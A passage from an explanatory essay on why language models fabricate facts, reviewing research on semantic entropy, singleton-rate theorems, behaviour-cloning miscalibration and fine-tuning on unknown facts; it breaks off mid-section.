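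The method detects only one kind of error. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post from the authors' research group, argues that "hallucination" is used too broadly, for almost every kind of error, although different errors may have different mechanisms. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar says the method won't catch a model that makes the same mistake consistently. A misconception common in the training text would get an entropy near zero.

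More recent models still show this variation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum* (2026) continues the work on measuring it, and Kalai and colleagues relied on it for a consistency check they ran in February 2026. We estimate from their scores that about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 changed when the model tried again, but only about a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5 did. The check removed the wrong answers that changed and left the ones that were the same both times.

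That is far more repetition than in the birthday example at a temperature of 1, where a wrong answer would hardly ever recur. The models may have given their top answers higher probabilities on these questions, they may have learned some of the errors from their training text, or post-training may have concentrated their probabilities, but we can't tell which from the scores.

Post-training seems to preserve some of the original signal. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its top answer did not match how often that answer was right. But models that did well on the questions still tended to give lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

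### Fabrication without random draws

Random sampling explains why made-up answers vary, but a model can also make things up without it. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable token. They asked for lists with more items than there were correct answers. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and ended with the number 1, for the first item. The rings have only five colours, so a model that kept going past five had to repeat itself or invent something.

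Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. A mid-sized Pythia model changed in the same way during pretraining. After a few billion tokens, it mainly repeated facts, and with more training it replaced some of the repetitions with correct answers and others with inventions.

Ivgi and colleagues also asked models about people who don't exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura. Invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the Pythia models abstained.

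These results count against a purely incentive-based explanation, because the Pythia base models' answers had never been graded. They also fit the text-modelling explanation well. People rarely write the same item six times in a list, so a model that imitates lists better will repeat itself less. If it has no more correct items to add, a plausible invented item fits the list better than a repeated one.

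The prompts push the models towards making up answers, since a list with "25" in its heading usually has 25 items. But the researchers also tried leaving out the number and including examples of lists that ended with an abstention, and the models still made up answers.

Models trained on instructions generally repeated themselves less and made things up more. The largest Llama 3 model was an exception, and often stopped early or changed the subject. Random sampling also made models repeat themselves less but make more things up.

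All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend is not a reliable guide to current assistants. GPT-5-mini is far more capable than any Pythia model, but it declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions. The experiment shows that better text prediction can turn obvious failures into convincing ones, but later training can evidently teach a model to abstain.

### What follows a made-up answer

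Once the program has drawn a date, every later token depends on it. If the poet's invented birthday is 15 June and the text turns to astrology, the model will probably call her a Gemini. It may give that word a probability close to 1, because the star sign is almost certain given the date, even though the model gave the date itself a probability of only 0.25%.

In pretraining, a language model learns to keep later details consistent with earlier ones. The age in the last paragraph of an obituary, for example, usually agrees with the date of birth in the first. But during pretraining the model predicts each word from what the human writer wrote before it, so it gets little practice at continuing from a date it has just made up. When it generates text, it continues from a made-up date as it would from one the obituary writer had researched.

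Ivgi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that something similar may happen even before the first word of an invented answer. Once a model has settled on a fallback, such as inventing an item, this may raise the scores of the tokens that carry it out. High probabilities could then hide uncertainty from an earlier stage of the computation. They don't measure this in their experiments on model size and training.

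One commenter on Astral Codex Ten describes conversations in which chatbots cite a source for a claim, insist that the source supports it when it doesn't, and finally offer a different source. Another commenter asked Google's AI search for a list of all Agatha Christie's novels with their murderers. For *The Mystery of the Blue Train*, the list gave two characters who are falsely accused in the book. Asked about that novel alone, the system gave the right murderer. These are anecdotes, but the second suggests that a model can fabricate an answer in one context and give the correct one in another, so a fabrication doesn't prove that the fact was missing from its training.

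Generating text one token at a time does not explain all fabrication. If the model drew the poet's whole birthday at once, with the same probabilities, it would be wrong just as often, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject "autocomplete" as the explanation. Token-by-token generation matters more after the date, when the model builds a consistent story around it.

### Does pretraining reward guessing?

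In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Alexander says that next-token training rewards guessing. He describes a model that starts with random internal numbers and predicts a token. When it is wrong, training adjusts it slightly towards the pattern that would have been right. He then asks the reader to imagine taking a hundred trillion history classes, in which one fake essay in a million is exactly right and earns a gold star, while the others carry no penalty.

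Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten replied that pretraining does penalise bad guesses, and on this point they are right. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to a wrong token is unavailable for the right one. In the birthday example, raising the favourite date from 10% to 90% increases the average loss from 5.63 to 7.39. Pretraining penalises confident errors heavily, unlike Alexander's exam, where a student loses nothing by bluffing.

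A closer comparison would be an exam where the student gets a list of all 365 dates and writes a probability next to each. Her teacher grades her by the logarithm of the probability she gave the correct date. If she knows nothing, she does best to write 1/365 next to every date, which accurately reports her ignorance. A clerk then draws one date at random according to her probabilities and reads it to the class as her answer. The class thinks she is bluffing, although she only wrote down probabilities. When a language model answers a question, the sampling program draws each token from the model's probabilities in the same way that the clerk draws the date.

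Another commenter raises a different problem with the word "guessing". If the teacher accepted only one particular essay, word for word, even an expert on the cotton gin would have almost no chance of producing it, because she could begin in so many correct ways. Much of what a model "guesses" in pretraining is this kind of wording, and a wrong prediction about it isn't a false statement. Alexander's essay treats all prediction as guessing, which makes it harder to see how an invented fact differs from other wrong predictions.

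Alexander is right, however, that pretraining never lets the model decline to predict. In his example, the model has to continue the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr." Even a very intelligent model can't work out the surname, but it still has to distribute 100% of its probability over the possible next tokens. It also has to give rare names some probability, because the loss is infinite if a token with zero probability turns up. The best possible predictor therefore gives a little probability to many unlikely continuations, and sampling will sometimes pick one. So pretraining can produce a system that always has an answer without ever rewarding bluffing.

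*Deep Gamblers* (2019) builds abstention into the penalty used to train classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. It adds an extra category for abstaining and borrows its penalty from horse betting, where a player can keep back some of her money. If a winning bet pays five times the stake, a player whose favourite has a 10% chance of winning does best not to bet.

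This would be awkward to apply to ordinary text, because a model that could pass whenever it was unsure of the next token would also pass when choosing between "big" and "large".

In a reply to a reader, Alexander suggests, with low confidence, that fabrication comes from pretraining and declines as post-training overrides it. Whether fabrication declines depends on how the grader scores abstention. Under binary grading, post-training would push the model from the 10% row of the birthday table towards the 100% row, until it named 3 October every time.

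## Why rarely mentioned facts are fabricated most

A base model invents a date for the little-known poet because its training text hardly mentions her. The more facts the text leaves out, the more often the model is in this position. We can estimate how often those missing facts will come up by counting the facts that the text states exactly once.

### Estimating what a sample leaves out

Suppose someone picks ten sentences at random from a town's newspapers, and each sentence gives one person's birthday. Four are about the mayor, three about the local football team's goalkeeper, and one each about a plumber, a teacher and a beekeeper. What is the chance that the next sentence picked will be about someone new?

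Three of the ten clippings are about a person who appears only once, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%. If we remove each clipping in turn, the other nine still mention the person it was about when that person is the mayor or the goalkeeper, but not when it is the plumber, the teacher or the beekeeper. So three times out of ten, the removed clipping would be about someone new to a reader who had seen only the other nine. An eleventh clipping should be about someone new roughly as often.

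Statisticians call the total probability of everything a sample has missed the missing mass. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the missing mass, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Kalai and colleagues rely on a guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz that holds for any distribution. For a million clippings, its formula puts the estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability. For ten, it allows an error of more than 100 points, so the 30% is only an illustration.

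The estimate is the number of people who appear once divided by the number of clippings, not by the number of people. Three of the five people (60%) appear once, but they account for only 30% of the clippings. Similarly, the singleton rate of a training text is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

### Why a calibrated model fabricates at about this rate

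Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected the missing mass to fabrication. They looked at arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Their result doesn't cover inequalities such as 17 < 252395, because a model can learn to compare numbers. They also assumed ideal training text, in which every statement is true and each document contains at most one arbitrary fact.

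The newspaper example illustrates their argument. A model that writes about birthdays the way the newspapers do should write about somebody new 30% of the time. It may know these people's names from other articles, but it has never read their birthdays. It has to guess among 365 dates, so almost all of these birthdays will be wrong. The model could avoid these errors by writing only about the five people in the clippings, but then it would no longer match the newspapers.

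For n training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is measured by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then comparing those probabilities with the average true frequency in each group. The next term is usually tiny because there are far more possible false statements than true ones. For example, Alexa Wilkins ate one lunch on Tuesday, but there are an enormous number of lunches she could have eaten instead. The last term is 0.7 percentage points for a million documents.

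The proof also assumes that, once the model has read the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala can weaken this assumption somewhat, but it still doesn't fit facts that follow a strong pattern. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, for example, a model can learn their habits and will fabricate less.

Calibration here concerns facts, not individual tokens. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is well calibrated word by word, but it mostly produces gibberish and so rarely makes a false factual claim. Kalai and Vempala use this distinction to explain why modern models fabricate more than trigram models did, even though developers trained both on similar text with similar objectives.

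Kalai and Vempala show that calibrated models need not fabricate more than this. They describe a program that memorises every fact in its training text. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, it produces a statement chosen at random from all those not in the text. Otherwise, it repeats a memorised fact. With high probability this program is close to calibrated, and it fabricates no more often than the singleton rate.

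This program memorises the beekeeper's birthday even though it appears only once in the training data, and is no more likely to get it wrong than the mayor's, which appears four times. The singleton rate therefore estimates how much is missing from the training data, and the once-mentioned facts used to calculate it are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Real models probably do get many once-mentioned facts wrong because they store them poorly, but those errors would be in addition to the ones the proof covers.

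### Judging an answer and producing one

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues derive this result from a more general one. They compare producing valid text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. They show that a model that is bad at judging will also make errors when it writes.

In this analysis, the set of plausible texts is finite and is divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, whose sizes are |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p, which gives the errors zero probability. The model generates text from its own distribution q, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to the errors.

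In the judging task, called "Is-It-Valid", someone tosses a coin to decide how to choose a text. If it lands heads, she picks a text from the training distribution, where every text is valid. If it lands tails, she picks one of the errors, each with the same chance. The judge sees the text but not how the coin landed.

We can turn any language model into a judge by looking up the probability q that it gives to the text. If this is greater than 1/|E|, the judge accepts the text as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability that each error would have if the model produced nothing but errors, all equally often. The judge's error rate is err_iiv, and the theorem is

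err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts that the judge would accept and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

To prove this, we can compare how much each accepted error adds to err and to err_iiv. An error comes up in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|), because the coin has to land tails first. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

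The judge can also reject valid texts. If these make up a share b of the training text, they add b/2 to the judge's error rate, since the coin lands heads half the time. The model gives the rejected texts, valid or not, a total probability of at least b − δ. Each valid one gets at most 1/|E|, and there are at most |V| of them, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. The model therefore gives errors a probability of at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, which is again twice what this case adds to the judge's error rate, minus the two corrections. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

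Suppose the texts give the birthdays of 100 people, all of whom the training text mentions equally often, and the model has learned 80 of the birthdays. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads a probability of 1% evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors, so the threshold is about 0.002747%. Each date for an unknown person gets about 0.002740%, so the judge rejects all of these dates, including the 20 correct ones. The judge makes no other mistakes, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training text both give 80% to the learned birthdays, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 20% − 0.27% = 19.73%, and the actual rate is 19.95%.

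### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala's original result covers neither questions nor the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both. Each of N training examples now consists of a question and either the right answer or "I don't know". The right answer to each question is random, so nobody can infer it from the answers to other questions. For any method of training, with a probability of at least 99%,

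err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set, which is 364 for birthdays.

If the training examples never give a person's birthday, training can't depend on it, so the proof can treat that birthday as if it were picked after training. The judge is then wrong about such birthdays half the time on average, however it treats the various dates. Twice its error rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates well.

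Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and the model is calibrated. The two formulas then give these limits:

| Training examples | Any calibrated model fabricates at least | Some calibrated model fabricates at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
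| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise this case by saying that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is close enough for very large training sets, but with fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower limit falls below zero and is uninformative.

More text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

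Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text has a limited effect on fabrication. In the theorem, a calibrated model says "I don't know" to a question as often as the training text does. If the text gives an answer half the time, so will the model, even if it was never trained on the correct one.

The theorem assumes that users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right if users mostly ask about obscure people, but a chatbot would make fewer errors if its users asked only about capital cities.

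### Testing the assumptions

Some of the assumptions make the result more convincing. Real training text contains mistakes, and a model that repeats them will have a higher error rate than the theorem's minimum. The analysis covers only plausible texts, but the theorem still holds if gibberish is included and counted as an error.

The theorem is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber acceptable ones. A true-or-false question has one wrong answer and two acceptable ones, the right answer and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2 and the lower limit is useless. The limit is also useless for a request for a poem, which has countless acceptable answers.

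Calibration is the assumption that matters most, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why pretraining should produce it. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives those texts a total probability of Q and their true share is P, its average log loss changes by

−P ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)Q)

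The slope of this expression at s = 1 is Q − P, which has absolute value δ. So if δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss should therefore have δ near zero, as long as it is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

This argument is about the loss on new text from the same source, which may differ from the loss on the training text. A program that only repeats the ten newspaper clippings has the lowest possible loss on them and never outputs anything false. But it assigns zero probability to an eleventh person, so its expected loss on new clippings is infinite. If the missing mass really is 30%, δ is also 30%, so the argument sets no lower limit on the program's errors.

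The program that always outputs "I don't know" avoids making up facts in the same way. If 1% of the training text consists of that reply, δ is 99%. Both programs are bad density estimators, meaning their probabilities poorly match how often people write each text. The theorem therefore implies that a model that never makes up arbitrary facts must be badly calibrated.

Good calibration at one threshold doesn't make a model good either, since giving every plausible text the same probability also makes δ zero.

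The preprint reproduces OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 before post-training as evidence that real base models are calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice exam, but choosing between four letters is very different from generating any of the things a model might say about people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues explain how an auditor could estimate δ by comparing training text with generated text, but they don't report doing this for a large model.

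Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration would not be enough to stop a model from fabricating. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data contain only truths, a model can't fabricate without innovation. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also fabricate, and that more training data alone won't prevent this. The reciting program avoids fabrication because it never makes a new claim, and its poor calibration is a side effect. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves out new truths that a model could work out, such as the answer to a sum.

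Some results from computability theory sound similar but mean something different. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model can learn every function that a computer can compute, so a model used for all kinds of problems must get some of them wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens this by constructing a single set of acceptable answers for which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data. These are worst-case results. Infinitely many inputs may still be a negligible share of what people ask, and the proofs give no reason to think that a model is more likely to get a birthday wrong than a capital city. Kalai and Vempala, by contrast, estimate a hallucination rate for a particular kind of fact, and warn against concluding that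 hallucination is inevitable.

### Why do models make up references?

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, should help predict which facts a model will make up. Most capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Many birthdays appear only in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what and where might appear exactly once. About half of what a calibrated model generates on the subject would then be false.

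Books and articles don't fit this pattern. Authors want people to notice their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet made-up references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with nonexistent cases. The theorem gives only a minimum rate of fabrication, so these errors don't contradict it, but something else must cause them.

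Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, meaning one that represents the facts badly even though they are in the training text. They note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Kalai and Vempala also point to limited capacity, since the model has to use the same internal numbers for many other kinds of information.

The general theorem also covers poor models. If opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type can achieve as a judge, with any threshold, then any model of that type has an error rate of at least 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ when generating text. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end in "his mind". In both cases the model uses only the words "out of", so it must get at least half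 of such sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on.

Counting letters is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reliably counts letters by spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data.

The poor-model explanation is plausible for references, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we can attribute made-up rare facts to the singleton rate and made-up common ones to a poor model. Testing the explanation would require measuring how well the best model of a given size can tell real titles from invented ones. Neither the preprint nor the 2026 paper measures this.

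Some made-up references may also have a simpler explanation, which is that no real reference fits the request. Kalai and Vempala remark that a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true completion. Similarly, a lawyer may ask for a precedent to support a weak argument when no such case exists. A model could then invent one even if it had memorised every real case.

The remedy depends on why the model fabricates a fact. If references are in the training text but the model stores them badly, it could look them up in a database built from that text. The database wouldn't help with the birthday of someone the text never mentions.

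### Experiments with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, calibration and fabrication are related. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in roughly a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

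Miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, and the theorem subtracts it, so the line need not reach 100%. The exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so Miao and Kearns treated the inequality as a guide and did not check it. Their results support the direction of the effect more than its size.

They then continued training four small transformer models on invented biographies whose singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind current chatbots.) The models fabricated less and learned faster when the singleton rate was lower.

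Miao and Kearns also deliberately made some models worse calibrated by repeating a few training examples many times. If the theorem holds in practice, this should allow a model to fabricate less. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, and the fabrication rate of the model T5-small fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

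For two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the same late repetition increased fabrication, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns suspect this is related to differences in architecture. Today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, so the 40% figure may not apply to them. We can't tell from the theorem which result to expect, because it only sets a minimum rate of fabrication. That minimum falls as miscalibration rises, but a model can always fabricate more than the minimum.

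Kalai and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship. But the work isn't fully independent, because the journal version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. The models are also tiny by current standards. The 20% singleton rate for birthdays remains hypothetical and wasn't measured from any real training text.

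### Does the theorem depend on next-word prediction?

Kalai and colleagues reject "autocomplete" as an explanation in the preprint, but in the abstract of their 2026 paper they write that next-word prediction and tests that measure accuracy both "reward unwarranted guessing".

The preprint and the 2026 paper use the same example for nearly opposite purposes. The preprint uses "Adam Kalai was born on" to illustrate the explanation it rejects. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues use almost the same words to show how pretraining leads to fabrication. They write that an autocomplete system trained on ideal text should spell correctly but may still make up the date.

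The theorem hasn't changed, though. The 2026 paper defines next-word prediction as writing the probability of a text as the product of each word's probability given the words before it. We can write any distribution over texts this way, so the definition doesn't rule any out.

The inequality itself holds for every possible model, including the program that always says "I don't know". For it to imply a lot of fabrication, three things have to be true:

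1. The model is close to calibrated at the threshold.
2. The model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.
3. Wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

None of these involves tokens, transformers or a reward for guessing. The phrase "reward unwarranted guessing" therefore fits the papers' argument about benchmarks better than it fits this theorem. The theorem supports a general form of the text-modelling explanation, in which a model fabricates because it matches the distribution of its training text without having learned all the facts in it.

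Producing text word by word may still cause errors beyond those the theorem predicts, because the model has to settle on each word after a limited amount of computation. An author can dictate a finished book one word at a time, but writing it usually takes many drafts. Kalai and Vempala note that predicting the next word and generating a whole document are equivalent only if we ignore how much computation each requires.

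## What a model learns from writers who know more than it does

A calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. But when an obituary writer says she doesn't know a date of birth, she is recording a gap in her own knowledge, which may have little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

Suppose that in 95% of the texts that mention a person's birthday, the writer knows the date and gives it, and in the other 5% she says she doesn't know. The model has learned 20% of these birthdays, and writers are equally likely to know the ones it has learned and the ones it hasn't. If the model imitates the writers as closely as it can, it outputs "I don't know" 5% of the time, whoever the person is. It gives a date it has learned in 19% of its replies (95% of 20%) and makes one up in 76% (95% of 80%).

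The result hardly changes if the writers and the model are ignorant about the same obscure people, which might seem more realistic. Even if the model has learned none of the birthdays that the writers don't know, it still abstains in only 5% of its replies, and it makes up an answer in 75% instead of 76%.

Pretraining would penalise a model for being more honest than this. For people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, its average log loss on the choice between giving a date and saying "I don't know" is about 0.20 if it gives "I don't know" a probability of 5%. The loss rises to about 4.38 if that probability is 99%, because the writers usually stated a date.

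Now compare this imitator with two models that maximise a score and can tell which birthdays they have learned. Ignoring the occasional lucky guess, they would reply as follows:

| What the model aims for | Learned dates | Made-up dates | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the writers | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| A score with no deduction for errors | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| A score that deducts 1 point per error | 20% | 0% | 80% |

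The first two rows look alike, so it is hard to tell from a chatbot's fabrications alone whether it is imitating or maximising a score. Abstentions are better evidence, because a fifth of the imitator's, or 1% of all its replies, concern birthdays it has learned, and neither score-maximiser would ever abstain on those.

If the model had learned 90% of the birthdays, it would make up only 9.5% of its replies, but it would still say "I don't know" 5% of the time. It would make up fewer answers because it had learned more birthdays, but it would be no better at admitting ignorance.

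### Guessing what the writer knew

Leo Gao described this problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a system to make the recorded actions of human experts as probable as possible, and pretraining on text is a very large case of it. In Gao's example, a person knows more than the model about some everyday matter, so she rarely needs to ask questions about it. A model that copies her will ask just as rarely, even though it needs the answers more often.

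The model must then act without the missing fact. If h stands for what the expert knew and x for what she did, the model's probability for x is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

with the sum running over everything she might have known. Drawing x from this distribution is equivalent to drawing h at random from the model's own estimates and then acting as if h were established. For a birthday, the model in effect picks a date and writes what someone who had looked up that date would write. Gao stresses that this happens silently, since nothing in the output marks the fact as a guess.

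A model's probabilities for what the writer will put next can be calibrated even when it produces a sentence, such as "She was born on 15 June", that is worded as if the reader could rely on it. Gao's title is about that wording, so it doesn't contradict the argument that maximum likelihood makes models calibrated, though it seems to.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) explains what happens after a model guesses, using an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. A model trained on many such records, which don't mention what she was told, learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

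Suppose the model now has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, which is reasonable, and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, then

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knew θ would open a. It is 1 for the right box and 0 for the wrong one, so her choice shows where the prize is. The model chooses without information about θ, so its choice is no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues therefore drop this factor for anything the model has generated, which leaves P(θ), or one half. In causal inference terms, they treat the model's action as an intervention instead of an observation.

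They also simulated a gambling task with five arms, in which the best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert picked the best arm 60% of the time. An imitator that counted its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. With the correction, it found the best arm in all three. The demonstration is small, and they ran no comparable test on a language model. Their language example is an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it's tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again the next time he asks.

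According to Ortega and colleagues, neither a more flexible model nor more data removes this error while the expert's knowledge stays hidden. The error shrinks if the rest of the text reveals what the expert knew. For example, a model that reads a birth certificate before writing the obituary doesn't have to guess the date of birth.

Their correction wouldn't prevent the first made-up date. The corrected model would still name a birthday at random, just as it still opens a box at random, but it would no longer treat that birthday as established in the sentences that follow. Gao's argument explains why the model names a date at all.

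### Demonstrations by people who know more

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to post-training in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and post-training on demonstrations to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, a demonstration that answers "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what it has stored. But a demonstration that answers "Solo" when asked for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to answer without having the fact stored, if the title isn't in the graph.

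The people who write these demonstrations can't see which facts the model has stored, and this causes a problem even when every answer is true. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, since the larger model has stored more facts.

Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorise that answer, which does no harm. But developers want the model to generalise to new questions, and the habit it generalises from such an example is producing an answer of the right kind, even when it doesn't know the correct one. Goldberg says this teaches the model to "lie", although the model isn't concealing a fact it knows.

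Schulman proposes using demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own answers, to teach it when to do so. The grader can do this without knowing what the model has stored, because made-up answers will mostly be wrong.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models trained on demonstrations hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. Either way, learning from demonstrations can apparently reduce fabrication overall, even if some of the demonstrations encourage it. The second objection was that post-training usually adjusts the whole network, so it may add "Solo" to the stored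 facts instead of teaching the model to make up answers. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

### Training a model on facts it doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they first prompted it in ten different ways for each question, such as "Where is Paris located?", and collected 170 answers to each. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of 36% of the questions in their collection.

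They then trained the model on sets of questions with correct answers. All the sets were the same size, but the share of unknown facts varied. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. This formula fits the results closely:

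accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

When the training set consisted entirely of facts that were new to the model, longer training lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The damage also spread to other kinds of questions. For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming a company's founder, though the effect was less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned to generate answers without drawing on its existing knowledge.

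This supports Schulman, but it isn't quite what he predicted. He was concerned with a model that answers when it lacks the fact. The model in this experiment already answered every question, and the training made it give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. It could have learned to bluff, or the training could have damaged its stored facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a third possibility from Sun and colleagues (2025). After a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned many new place names might then give them as answers to the wrong questions, without having acquired a general habit of guessing.

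A second experiment by Gekhman and colleagues bears more directly on abstention. They took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Multiplying their figures out gives these results per hundred test questions:

| Answers to unknown facts in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
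| Correct answers, trained to the end | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know", trained to the end | 34 | 21 | 44 |

The new answers cut the errors by more than half and cost about 7 right answers when training stopped early.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why the new answers work. When a model can't fit the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions generally look like. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

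They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. In one experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, so were the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions. When those right answers were all B or C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. On familiar questions, both versions of the model favoured the right letter.

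They also trained three versions on trivia questions:

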